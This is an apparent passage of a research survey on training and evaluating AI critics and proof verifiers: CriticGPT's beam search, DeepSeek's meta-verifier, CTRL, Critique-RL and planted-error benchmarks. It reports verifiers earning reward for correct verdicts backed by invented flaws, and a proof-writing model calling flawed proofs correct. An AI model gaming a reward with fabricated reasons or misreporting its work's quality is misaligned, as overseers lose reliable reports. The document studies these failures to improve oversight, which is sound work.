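The gap was larger on inserted bugs, where raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than people did, and CriticGPT caught the most. The exact shares of bugs caught appear only in a chart. If anything, the inserted bugs put the models at a disadvantage, because contractors had designed them to get past a model.

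McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why people did so badly. They believe the main reason is that people working alone made fewer comments. The second is that contractors sometimes didn't know the particular library or subject, and the third is that some bugs were hard to find. The first reason matters for the trade-off because it means part of the models' lead in recall came from making more comments.

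However, the paper's charts show nitpicks and hallucinated problems in a much larger share of model critiques than human ones. CriticGPT produced substantially fewer of these than ChatGPT, but the researchers still call the absolute rate "quite high". People working with CriticGPT had rates between those of people alone and CriticGPT alone.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided people, even though CriticGPT raised more spurious objections and the raters were instructed to favour accurate critiques without nitpicks. They apparently thought the additional bugs it caught made up for the spurious objections. But they had a description of the known bug, so they could quickly confirm the most important comment. A programmer without that description would have to check every comment, and might find the false ones more annoying.

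In addition to the tests with known bugs, the researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on a large number of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

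The difference between 24% and 6% shouldn't be attributed entirely to better reading. The critic selected the answers that people reviewed again, and those were probably worse than average. It also showed reviewers where to look. Some reviewers may have believed false alarms, and there were no inserted bugs to check their judgments against. The other 76% of cases can't all be counted as false alarms, because a critique can be correct about a flaw too small to change the rating much. Still, the result makes it likely that many "flawless" answers in the training data had serious flaws that one careful person had missed.

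### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning alone produced a critic with a fixed balance between missing flaws and reporting false ones, and the researchers wanted to be able to adjust it. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, has the critic write many versions of a critique and then picks one based on how much weight the user gives to length.

CriticGPT writes in a fixed format, in which it quotes a passage of the code and then comments on it. The researchers call the quoted passage a highlight. The search works as follows:

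1. The program types the marker that opens a highlight, which forces the critic to quote some part of the code. The critic then continues in four different ways, producing four critiques.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program deletes the sign that ends each of the two critiques, along with any final paragraph that has no highlight. It then types the opening marker again, so that the critic has to find another passage to comment on. The critic continues each critique in four ways, which gives eight new ones.
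4. The program again keeps the best two and repeats the previous step, until there have been four rounds in all.
5. From all the critiques written in any round, the program picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

The first round produces four candidates and each of the other three produces eight, so there are 28 in total. In general, with *n* continuations, *k* survivors and *d* rounds, the number is

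n × [k × (d − 1) + 1]

which is 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28 for the values above.

The length modifier is a bonus for each additional highlight. Suppose, to take an invented case, that the best three candidates have two, four and six highlights. The reward model gives them 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1, perhaps because the longer ones contain more doubtful objections. The choice then depends on the modifier:

| Highlights | Reward score | Total with modifier 0 | Total with modifier 0.2 | Total with modifier 0.4 |
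|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | **2.5** |

The program picks the shortest critique when the modifier is 0, the middle one when it is 0.2, and the longest when it is 0.4. Going from two highlights to four lowers the reward by 0.3 points, or 0.15 per highlight, and going from four to six lowers it by 0.3 per highlight. The program therefore picks the four-highlight critique at any modifier between 0.15 and 0.3. By setting the modifier, a user decides how much predicted quality to give up for one more highlight.

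The modifier affects only the last step, because the earlier rounds keep the critiques with the highest reward scores. The same 28 candidates can therefore supply a short, cautious critique or a long, thorough one without retraining the critic. For CriticGPT, the researchers tried four values, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights. Unless they say otherwise, "CriticGPT" in their results means the setting with an average of four highlights.

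The quality of the critiques depends heavily on the reward model, because the forced markers push the critic to keep objecting whether or not any flaws remain. Each of the 28 candidates has at least one highlight, even if the program is perfect. Saunders and colleagues had the same difficulty with their critics of summaries. The search can select a short critique of a sound program, but it cannot return an empty one.

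### The curve

For the naturally occurring bugs, McAleese and colleagues plotted each critic's comprehensiveness against how well it avoided nitpicks and hallucinated problems. As the length modifier rises, CriticGPT becomes more comprehensive but also raises more spurious objections. The four settings form a frontier, meaning that none beats another on both measures.

Throughout the CriticGPT project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to mention a given bug. Models that hallucinated more often also tended to catch more bugs, both inserted and natural.

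CriticGPT without search was much more careful than ordinary ChatGPT but less comprehensive on natural bugs. The researchers say it was less comprehensive because reinforcement learning had made it more conservative and because it had received less training than the production version of ChatGPT. To separate these effects, they trained another ChatGPT with a smaller budget, closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT without search was both more careful and more comprehensive than this version. So training on critiques can reduce missed flaws and spurious comments together, at least compared with a model with a similar training budget, while search reduces one but increases the other.

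CriticGPT was cautious partly because of the kind of bugs in its training data. It learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, which is why its advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on natural bugs. A critic can look precise partly because it omits whole categories of flaw. The search made up for some of this and improved results on both inserted and natural bugs.

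Using CriticGPT's reward model to choose among ChatGPT's critiques also made them more comprehensive. But they never became as precise as CriticGPT's, and even at the shortest setting they averaged four highlights. Good selection evidently can't fully compensate for a model that rarely writes short, accurate critiques.

Both axes of the chart show win rates, so it isn't a plot of recall against precision. A higher point means that raters more often thought one critique was freer of spurious comments than another, but it doesn't show how many such comments there were. Raters also marked whether a critique had *at least one* nitpick or fake problem, which is more likely in a longer critique, so part of the downward slope would appear even if the additional comments were as good as the first ones. The paper doesn't report the share of valid comments at each setting, which would show how much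 of the slope comes from length alone.

Every program in the two test sets had a known bug, so the curve also doesn't show how often CriticGPT would object to sound code. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured this with much newer models and without human raters. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and hidden tests identified 110 that were defective and 150 that were correct. All of them had already passed visible tests, so the remaining bugs were hard to find. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another company, then read each function eight times and could block it if it found a serious problem.

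The auditor blocked 10.7% of the defective functions in a single reading. When one objection in any of eight readings was enough to block a function, the auditor blocked 30.0% of the defective functions, but also 16.0% of the correct ones. Twenty readings by three sets of auditors blocked 48.2% of the defective functions and 36.0% of the correct ones. Adding readings has much the same effect as writing a longer critique, in that it catches more flaws but raises more false alarms.

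Dong also found that changing the threshold for an objection can reverse which model flags more defective functions. A stronger model from the same company as Claude Haiku blocked 26.4 percentage points fewer of the defective functions than GPT-5.6 Terra, and only 3.3% of the correct ones. But when Dong also counted minor findings, which don't block a function, the stronger model flagged 59.1% of the defective functions and 34.0% of the correct ones, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The analysis was exploratory and the two models used different sampling settings, but it suggests that the stronger model had detected many problems and rated them as minor.

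Even hidden tests are an imperfect measure of whether a function is correct. Of the 57 defective functions that none of the first three sets of auditors blocked, two AI raters later judged that 44 failed on behaviour the task description didn't specify. If the raters are right, a careful reader could hardly have known that those 44 functions were wrong.

### People working with the critic

The result for people working with CriticGPT lies beyond the frontier on the CriticGPT chart. They made fewer spurious comments than CriticGPT alone did at a similar level of comprehensiveness.

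The way the contractors worked explains most of this. They started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones. They were therefore mainly filtering CriticGPT's comments, which can remove false alarms but can't catch bugs that CriticGPT missed.

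Critic B from the earlier example made ten comments on a program with five flaws, and four were correct. If a person deletes four of its six false alarms, precision rises from 0.40 to 0.67 while recall stays at 0.80. If the person also deletes one correct comment by mistake, precision and recall are both 0.60. Human filtering helps as long as people are more likely to delete a false alarm than a correct comment.

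Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques contained fewer hallucinated problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people working alone.

The teams did better than CriticGPT alone on some measures but not others. On overall quality, the teams beat unaided people in 60.4% of comparisons and CriticGPT beat unaided people in 62.8%, a difference well within the uncertainty. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the team as failing to exceed the AI's own performance. That is fair if the measure is comprehensiveness or overall preference. But the teams reached about the same overall rating with fewer spurious comments, which would matter most to someone for whom false alarms are a serious problem.

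In an experiment at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues also tested how the form of AI help affects people's judgment. Raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The researchers focused on 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about, and showed different groups of raters different parts of its output. Raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall.

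In a later round, when the raters had more practice, even the quotations no longer helped. The full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate than they were on their own.

CriticGPT's critiques resemble the full output more than the quotations, since they tell the reader what is wrong and why. However, their readers could run the code and had, on average, far more relevant training than people recruited online to check facts. McAleese and colleagues counted what was in the finished critiques, while Jain and colleagues counted correct verdicts. A team can write a more thorough critique and still reach the wrong verdict if it keeps one convincing false alarm. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems, but did not say how often.

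### How far the raters agreed

All these comparisons rely on contractors' judgments, and the contractors agreed much more on some questions than on others. The researchers measured agreement on each question with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

Raters agreed most on whether a critique had caught the known bug. They agreed considerably less on whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or hallucinated a problem, though the values appear only in a chart. The known bug is easier to agree on because raters can compare a comment with a written description of it. For the other judgments, they have to know what else is wrong with the program, whether an unfamiliar claim is true, or how minor a point must be to count as a nitpick.

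Contractors also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They disagreed most on ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answers, where they had no reference bug. They agreed much more when the code had an inserted bug and they were given a description of it.

The curve is less reliable than the figures for inserted bugs because both of its axes come from questions on which agreement was low. If the disagreement was random, it would have pulled the win rates towards 50% and made the critics look more alike than they were. For example, if careful raters would prefer one critic 70% of the time but a third of the answers are guesses, the measured win rate would be about 63%. In that case, the real trade-off could be steeper than the chart suggests.

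But some disagreement may be systematic. One rater may consistently consider warnings about error messages useful while another consistently considers them nitpicks, so the result would depend on who did the rating. Raters can also agree and be wrong, since raters who all lack the same knowledge could accept the same hallucinated bug. OpenAI had more experienced contractors review a sample of the ratings, a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks. This would catch carelessness more easily than gaps in knowledge that the reviewers shared with the raters.

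### Contest problems and the choice of balance

The main experiment measured whether people and critics found bugs. Another experiment tested more directly whether critiques help people give better ratings, which was OpenAI's purpose. It used difficult programming problems similar to those in DeepMind's Code Contests collection. The researchers sampled ChatGPT repeatedly until they had one solution that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. Contractors then had twenty minutes to choose the correct solution without running the code. Some of them saw a critique of each solution.

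The critiques made no significant difference. People did worse as the problems got harder, and the critics could not find the bugs that would have helped. McAleese and colleagues had used a great many samples to find each solution but only one to write each critique, and they suspect this put the critics at a disadvantage. They also used an early critic without Force Sampling Beam Search, and did not seriously test whether more computation would have helped. The result therefore leaves open whether critics can help with hard problems, but it shows that success at finding inserted bugs in ordinary code doesn't automatically carry over to choosing correct answers, even for the same kind of contractor.

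The researchers also did not find out which point on the curve is best for RLHF. A cautious critic would leave more bad answers with good ratings, while a thorough one would cause more good answers to get bad ratings. To compare the settings properly, OpenAI would have had to collect separate human ratings for each one, train a model on each set of ratings and see which model wrote the best code. The researchers considered this too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data.

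They give a reason to doubt the assumption. A critic may remove some human biases but introduce others, and its mistakes are likely to be consistent. When different raters make unrelated mistakes, many cancel out over thousands of ratings. But if a critic repeatedly persuades raters that some harmless way of writing code is dangerous, the model in training will learn to avoid it. Comparing critiques can't detect this, because the harm appears only in the behaviour of the model that learns from the ratings.

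OpenAI said in its announcement that it was beginning to bring models like CriticGPT into its rating process. Trębacz and colleagues, including one of CriticGPT's developers, later wrote that the model was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", although it influenced the code reviewer they built for Codex.

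## Training critics not to invent flaws

The contractors who trained CriticGPT rated whole critiques by hand. It takes less human work to check only the critic's final mark. Trainers give the critic work that experts have already marked, ask it for a list of flaws and a mark, and reward it when its mark agrees with the experts'. Nobody has to read the list, because it doesn't affect the reward. But this means a critic that correctly marks a proof as bad gets the same reward whether the flaws it lists are real or invented.

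Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem while training a proof verifier at the Chinese company DeepSeek. A verifier is a critic that also gives a verdict. Theirs summarises the problems it finds in a proof and then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error. For a true score s and a predicted score s′, the reward was

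1 − |s′ − s|

as long as the answer followed the required format.

Suppose a proof deserves a 0 because it divides by a quantity that may be zero. The verifier gives it a 0 but blames a correct step instead. The reward is 1 − |0 − 0| = 1, the same as for finding the real mistake. If many of the training proofs are bad, a verifier can do fairly well by guessing that a proof is bad and making up a reason.

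Models that judge other kinds of text have the same weakness. *R-Align* (2026) defines "spurious correctness" as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match those of a reference judgment. It finds that the match between reasons helps predict how well a model trained with the judge performs, beyond what the accuracy of the verdicts predicts. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes proof verifiers that began to repeat phrases and interrupt themselves during training but still reached some correct verdicts. It adds a second model that cancels the reward for such output, but this model doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluently described but invented flaw would still pass.

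### Meta-verification

Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the flaws cited in the verifier's analysis exist and justify the verifier's score. The analysis gets a 0 if all the cited flaws are invalid and a 0.5 if only some are. If all are valid, it gets a 1, or a 0.5 if it is badly worded or its score doesn't fit the flaws. The verifier's new reward is its old reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score.

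For a proof whose true score is 0, this gives:

| The verifier's analysis | Old reward | Meta-verifier's score | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the fatal flaw, predicts 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites only an invented flaw, predicts 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cites the fatal flaw and an invented one, predicts 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cites no flaw, predicts 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the two scores matters because averaging them would still give the invented flaw in the second row a reward of 0.5. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also multiplies a reward for reasons by a reward for the verdict, for models that compare two answers. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies DeepSeek's scheme to models that check images.

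To train the meta-verifier, the researchers first trained an ordinary verifier with the old reward. Mathematical experts then scored its analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those scores. Like the verifier's old reward, the meta-verifier's reward depended only on whether its score was right, so it may also reach correct scores for invented reasons. Those invented reasons matter less than the verifier's, because the verifier's training uses only the meta-verifier's score.

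With the new reward, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the proofs' scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier was trained to score well with it. This measure would rise whether the verifier learned to cite real flaws or false ones that the meta-verifier accepts. The average also includes analyses that report no flaws, which normally score 1, so 0.96 is not the share of reported flaws that are real.

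The instructions deliberately tell the meta-verifier to accept an analysis that finds no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. The meta-check therefore measures only precision. The old reward does penalize a verifier that reports no flaws in a bad proof, as the last row of the table shows. But one real flaw is usually enough to justify a low score, so a verifier that names one fatal flaw and misses four others can earn full reward.

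The scheme even discourages long lists of objections, because they are more likely to include an invalid one. If each objection independently has a 90% chance of being valid, the expected score from the meta-verifier is 0.90 for one objection but only 0.67 for ten. OpenAI could use Force Sampling Beam Search to choose the length of a critique after training, whereas this reward trains the verifier to prefer short ones.

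Shao and colleagues used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs, and this model had the opposite fault. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore gave the proof 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%. A wrong proof gets 0.24 if the model assesses it accurately and nothing if the model calls it perfect.

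### Testing the reward against expert verdicts

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test of rewarding reasons. Experts annotated language models' proofs for university-level problems, marking the first fatal error, any minor errors before it, and the reasons. A model then compared each verifier's analysis with these notes and gave the verifier a reward of 1 for finding everything that mattered, 0.75 for finding the main error but missing minor ones or adding a few false alarms, 0.5 for reaching the right verdict with poor reasons, and 0 for the wrong verdict.

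One annotated proof is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. It shows that only a circle satisfies a condition that any shortest curve must meet, and concludes that the circle is the shortest. This is a fatal error because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. An earlier step also has a minor mistake in a sign convention. A verifier would earn 1 for finding both errors, 0.75 for finding only the fatal one, and 0.5 for finding only the sign mistake.

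Kong and colleagues' reward uses the experts' notes, so it can penalize missed flaws as well as invented ones. DeepSeek's meta-verifier can't penalize missed flaws, but it works without expert notes on each proof, whereas Kong and colleagues needed about 2,000 expert annotations. Their reward is also more lenient towards invented flaws. A verifier that rejects a bad proof for a made-up reason still gets 0.5, while DeepSeek's would get nothing.

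They tested each step of their training on 94 proofs that the verifier had not seen:

| Version of the verifier | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 76.1% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| Reward for reasons as well | 72.1% | 66.1% |
| Plus more difficult annotated proofs | 79.8% | 56.8% |
| Plus more sound proofs | 77.0% | 81.4% |
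| Accepting a proof only if eight checks all pass | 85.0% | 79.4% |

This test uses the experts' verdicts, which the verifier can't influence. Rewarding reasons helped the verifier reject flawed proofs without making it reject more of the sound ones. The improvement is only about five percentage points, which is a few proofs on a test this small.

The makeup of the training data had a bigger effect on how the verifier judged sound proofs. The researchers had chosen difficult proofs for annotation, most of which contained errors, so the verifier learned to reject too readily. To correct this, they had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, which produced about 1,200 more sound proofs. The share of sound proofs accepted then rose from 56.8% to 81.4%, while the share of flawed proofs rejected fell by less than three percentage points. A critic trained mostly on bad work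 may therefore raise false alarms even if its reward penalises them.

### Sampling many analyses

DeepSeek's reward leaves the verifier little reason to look for a second flaw, and one analysis may miss even the first. Shao and colleagues make up for this by sampling. More analyses give a better chance that at least one catches a real flaw, and the meta-verifier can then check each reported flaw, which is easier than finding one. They use this to label new proofs without human help:

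1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes m separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least k valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a flaw that survives the checks, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard any remaining proof or send it to experts.

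Suppose each proof gets 8 analyses (n = 8), every analysis that reports a flaw gives the proof a 0, and at least 2 of these reports must be confirmed for the proof to be labeled 0 (k = 2). If each analysis has a 30% chance of finding the fatal flaw in a bad proof, and the checks always confirm it, about 74% of bad proofs get the correct label, 20% go to experts or are thrown out, and 6% wrongly get a perfect score. If each analysis of a sound proof has a 10% chance of inventing a flaw, and the m checks remove nine out of ten invented flaws, about 0.3% of sound proofs get a 0, compared with 19% without the checks.

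These calculations assume that the analyses make unrelated mistakes. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, a thousand analyses will miss it too, and the perfect score will train the next version of the verifier to accept it. DeepSeek also trained one model to do both the verifying and the meta-verifying, so both steps may miss the same errors.

Automatic labels completely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure. The finished system's proofs provide some outside evidence. Experts gave them 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and the proofs of problems the system fully solved had passed all 64 checks by the model's own verifier. Those results make it unlikely that the verifier was accepting bad proofs indiscriminately, but they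 don't measure how many of its objections were real.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, also replace human labels with repeated checks, but they take a majority vote of the checks on each step of a solution. When they labelled 788 steps by hand, the majority of 16 checks agreed with their labels on 89% of steps, and a single check on 76%. They then trained models on the automatic labels and tested how well the models found the first wrong step in a solution. The score was the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. Models trained on the majority-vote labels scored 67.5, compared with 66.4 for models trained on labels from a checker that had been shown the correct final answer. Seeing the answer had led that checker to mark sound steps as wrong when a solution ended in the wrong answer.

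With labels for individual steps, a reward can also punish a critic that objects to everything. For a flawed proof, *LeanPRM* (2026) multiplies the share of correct steps that the verifier marks as correct by the share of incorrect steps that it marks as incorrect. A verifier that flags every step scores zero on the first share, and one that flags none scores zero on the second, so neither earns a reward for its step labels.

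### Rewarding successful revisions

Another approach is to judge a critique by the revision it leads to. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to programs, using a method called CTRL. One model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the first model revises it. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The critic doesn't see the test results when it writes the critique.

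A false alarm about a correct program now has a cost, because it may lead the other model to break the program. Xie and colleagues measured how often this happened on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The figures are percentages of all the problems:

| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88 |
| Before training | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
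| After imitating model-written critiques | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

Only 7.88% of the programs were correct to begin with. A critic trained to imitate critiques written with access to test results fixed more wrong programs than before, but it also broke 38% of the correct ones, which cancelled the entire gain. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of correct programs broken to 11% and increased the number of repairs. At least on this task, it reduced both missed flaws and harmful false alarms.

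False alarms matter more when most of the work is sound. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, 77.83% of the programs were correct before any critique. Critiques by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fixed 3.81% of the programs but broke 4.18%, leaving fewer correct than before. The CTRL critic fixed only 2.43% but broke just 1.43%.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied similar rewards on mathematics problems and found that small changes could make a critic too cautious or too aggressive. When the reward was simply whether the revised answer was correct, the critic tended to leave answers alone, including wrong ones. Another reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. The critic trained with it corrected more wrong answers but did not reduce the rate at which right answers became wrong.

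Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose an objection always spoils a right answer and repairs a wrong one half the time, while silence changes nothing. Under the first reward, the critic should object only if the answer has at least a 67% chance of being wrong. Under the second, it should object even if the answer has a 71% chance of being right. So even a critic that estimated these chances accurately would behave very differently under the two rewards.

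Xi and colleagues think the underlying problem is that these critics never learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. With each reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer and worse at judging the other. *Critique-RL* therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first stage, the critic gets a reward for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. In the second, it gets a reward for a correct revision, a smaller reward for the judgment, and a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic.

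The first stage alone has the same loophole as DeepSeek's original reward, since it rewards a correct verdict regardless of the reasons given. The second stage partly closes the loophole, because an invented flaw is less likely to help anyone repair an answer.

A critic based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, raised the share of correct answers on a standard mathematics test from 45.74% to 58.40%, compared with 53.86% for CTRL in the same setting. It correctly judged 85.20% of the original answers, against 71.42% for CTRL. Training charts also show a fall in the share of correct answers that became wrong after critique. One critic trained only by imitation lowered the same model's accuracy on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice problems, from 63.39% to 59.45%.

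Rewarding revisions has its own weakness, because nobody checks whether the critique is true. A model told that step three is wrong may reread its whole answer and correct step five, and the critic is still rewarded. The critic also loses no reward for a nitpick that leads to a harmless change, so neither method teaches it to leave nitpicks out. Rewarding revisions also requires tests or known answers, which scientific papers and most mathematical proofs lack.

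### Pessimistic verification

A user can make a verifier stricter without further training by rejecting a proof if any of several runs reports an error, as Dong did with Python functions. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested this rule on human-graded solutions to olympiad problems. In their most efficient version, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it reports an error. This takes at most seven checks.

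On 1,000 solutions, a single check by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini caught about 66% of the flawed proofs (calculated from other reported figures) and wrongly rejected 8.3% of the sound ones. With the pessimistic rule, it caught 81.6% and wrongly rejected 15.0%. Rejecting a proof only when most checks found an error made almost no difference, because many errors are so hard to spot that most checks miss them.

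The rule may reject fewer sound proofs than the human marks suggest. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the rejected proofs that the human markers had passed. Of 20 that GPT-5-mini rejected, they judged that 10 had a critical error the markers had overlooked, 6 had a minor one and 4 were rejected for nonsensical reasons. For the larger GPT-5, the numbers were 9, 9 and 2. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, gave nonsensical reasons for 18 of its 20 rejections. The researchers were judging their own method, so these counts may overstate how well it works. Still, the rule seems to work well only with a model that rarely invents errors.

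Kong and colleagues' verifier had already learned to avoid false alarms. Consistent with this, requiring each proof to pass eight checks raised the rejection rate for flawed proofs by 8 percentage points and lowered the acceptance rate for sound proofs by 2. Such strictness is better suited to the automatic training checks that Trębacz and colleagues describe than to tools for human readers.

### Where proof verifiers stood in July 2026

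Kong and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on 888 proofs with expert annotations. At its highest setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs and accepted 78.9% of the sound ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the sound proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the flawed ones. Like Claude, most models tended to miss flaws.

Right verdicts often came with wrong or incomplete reasons. When the researchers also scored the reasons, on the 0-to-1 scale they had used in training, GPT-5.5's result on flawed proofs dropped from 73.3 to 55.1, an average of about 0.75 for each proof it correctly rejected. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best result on this measure, 55.8.

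Excessive strictness accounted for 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 rejections of sound proofs in the researchers' error analysis. For example, it treated routine omissions and unusual but equivalent notation as real errors. A meta-verifier that checks only whether a cited flaw exists could accept many of these criticisms, because the omissions are real. It also has to check whether the flaw justifies the verdict, as DeepSeek's does.

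The benchmark's experts did not have to annotate a proof beyond its first fatal error, since the argument has already failed by then. A verifier therefore loses nothing for missing later errors. An objection to a later step doesn't count as a false alarm just because the experts' notes lack it, though it can if it misrepresents the proof. This scoring avoids penalising verifiers for reporting real flaws that nobody listed, but it also means that the benchmark doesn't properly measure recall or precision in that part of the proof. A verifier that finds the fatal error can add several doubtful objections to later steps with little risk to its score.

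## Planted errors in research papers

Most tests of AI reviewers on scientific papers work like OpenAI's tests with inserted bugs. The tester takes a published paper, introduces a known error by changing or deleting something, and checks whether the AI names that error in its review.

Researchers tested human reviewers this way long before they tested AI. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer spotted more than five. *Keep calm and carry on* describes another experiment, in which reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* read papers with nine major errors each and found about three on average. The papers and errors differ too much for a direct comparison with AI, but human recall is evidently not high either.

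### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, with help from the AI model Claude. The errors were of many kinds, including bad statistics and unsupported causal claims. The first version was too easy, so Litvak also began deleting information, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. An LLM judge then checked which planted errors each review had caught.

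| System | Findings | Planted errors caught | Caught per 100 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 704 | 66 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 512 | 71 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 421 | 60 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 356 | 60 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 310 | 59 | 19 |
| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | 305 | 57 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 278 | 56 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 227 | 52 | 23 |
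| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 203 | 42 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 200 | 36 | 18 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | 125 | 30 | 24 |

Ranking the systems by number of findings gives the same order as ranking them by errors caught, except at the top. GPT-5.5 reported 704 findings and caught 66 errors when it answered directly, but reported 512 and caught 71 when it reasoned at length first. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 also reported a third fewer findings, but it caught four fewer errors. Litvak warns that gaps of a few errors mean little with a sample this small, so it is unclear whether reasoning changed how many errors either model caught.

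Longer lists also brought diminishing returns. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made 477 more findings than Claude Opus 4.8 and caught 14 more errors. The last column of the table doesn't measure precision, because the original papers have flaws of their own and nobody checked whether findings that didn't match a planted error were correct. The comparison also doesn't separate list length from model ability, since a better model may write a longer list because it finds more flaws.

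### One list cut at different lengths

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) make it easier to separate the two in *FLAWS*. They asked each model to list up to ten passages that might contain a serious error, most important first, which let them count how often the planted error was first, in the top three or anywhere on the list.

The benchmark has 713 altered copies of machine learning papers, each with one planted error. Some papers appear twice, once with an error written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and once with one written by GPT-5. Every error is meant to undermine one of the paper's main claims. These are the results for five models from 2025:

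| Model | Usual number of passages listed | Error in first place | Error in first three | Error anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 9 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 4–5 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5's recall was 3.5 percentage points higher than Gemini's on the first three passages each model listed, and 19.3 points higher on the whole list. DeepSeek and Grok tied on the first three, but DeepSeek was 12 points ahead on the whole list. Much of the difference in recall between these models therefore came from how many passages they listed.

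The later passages were less likely to contain the planted error. GPT-5's first passage contained it in 9.0% of the copies, and the next two added about 5 points each. The rest added only about 3 points each, but together they doubled its recall. A reader would gain little by choosing DeepSeek over Grok if they had time to check only three passages per paper, but a good deal if they had time for nine.

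### Short lists and pooled models

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* covers a wider range of subjects, with 3,365 planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. The best result came from OpenAIReview, an open-source system that checks a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the rest. Using GPT-5.5, it caught 71.6% of the errors in a subset of 24 papers, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 given the whole paper and a single prompt.

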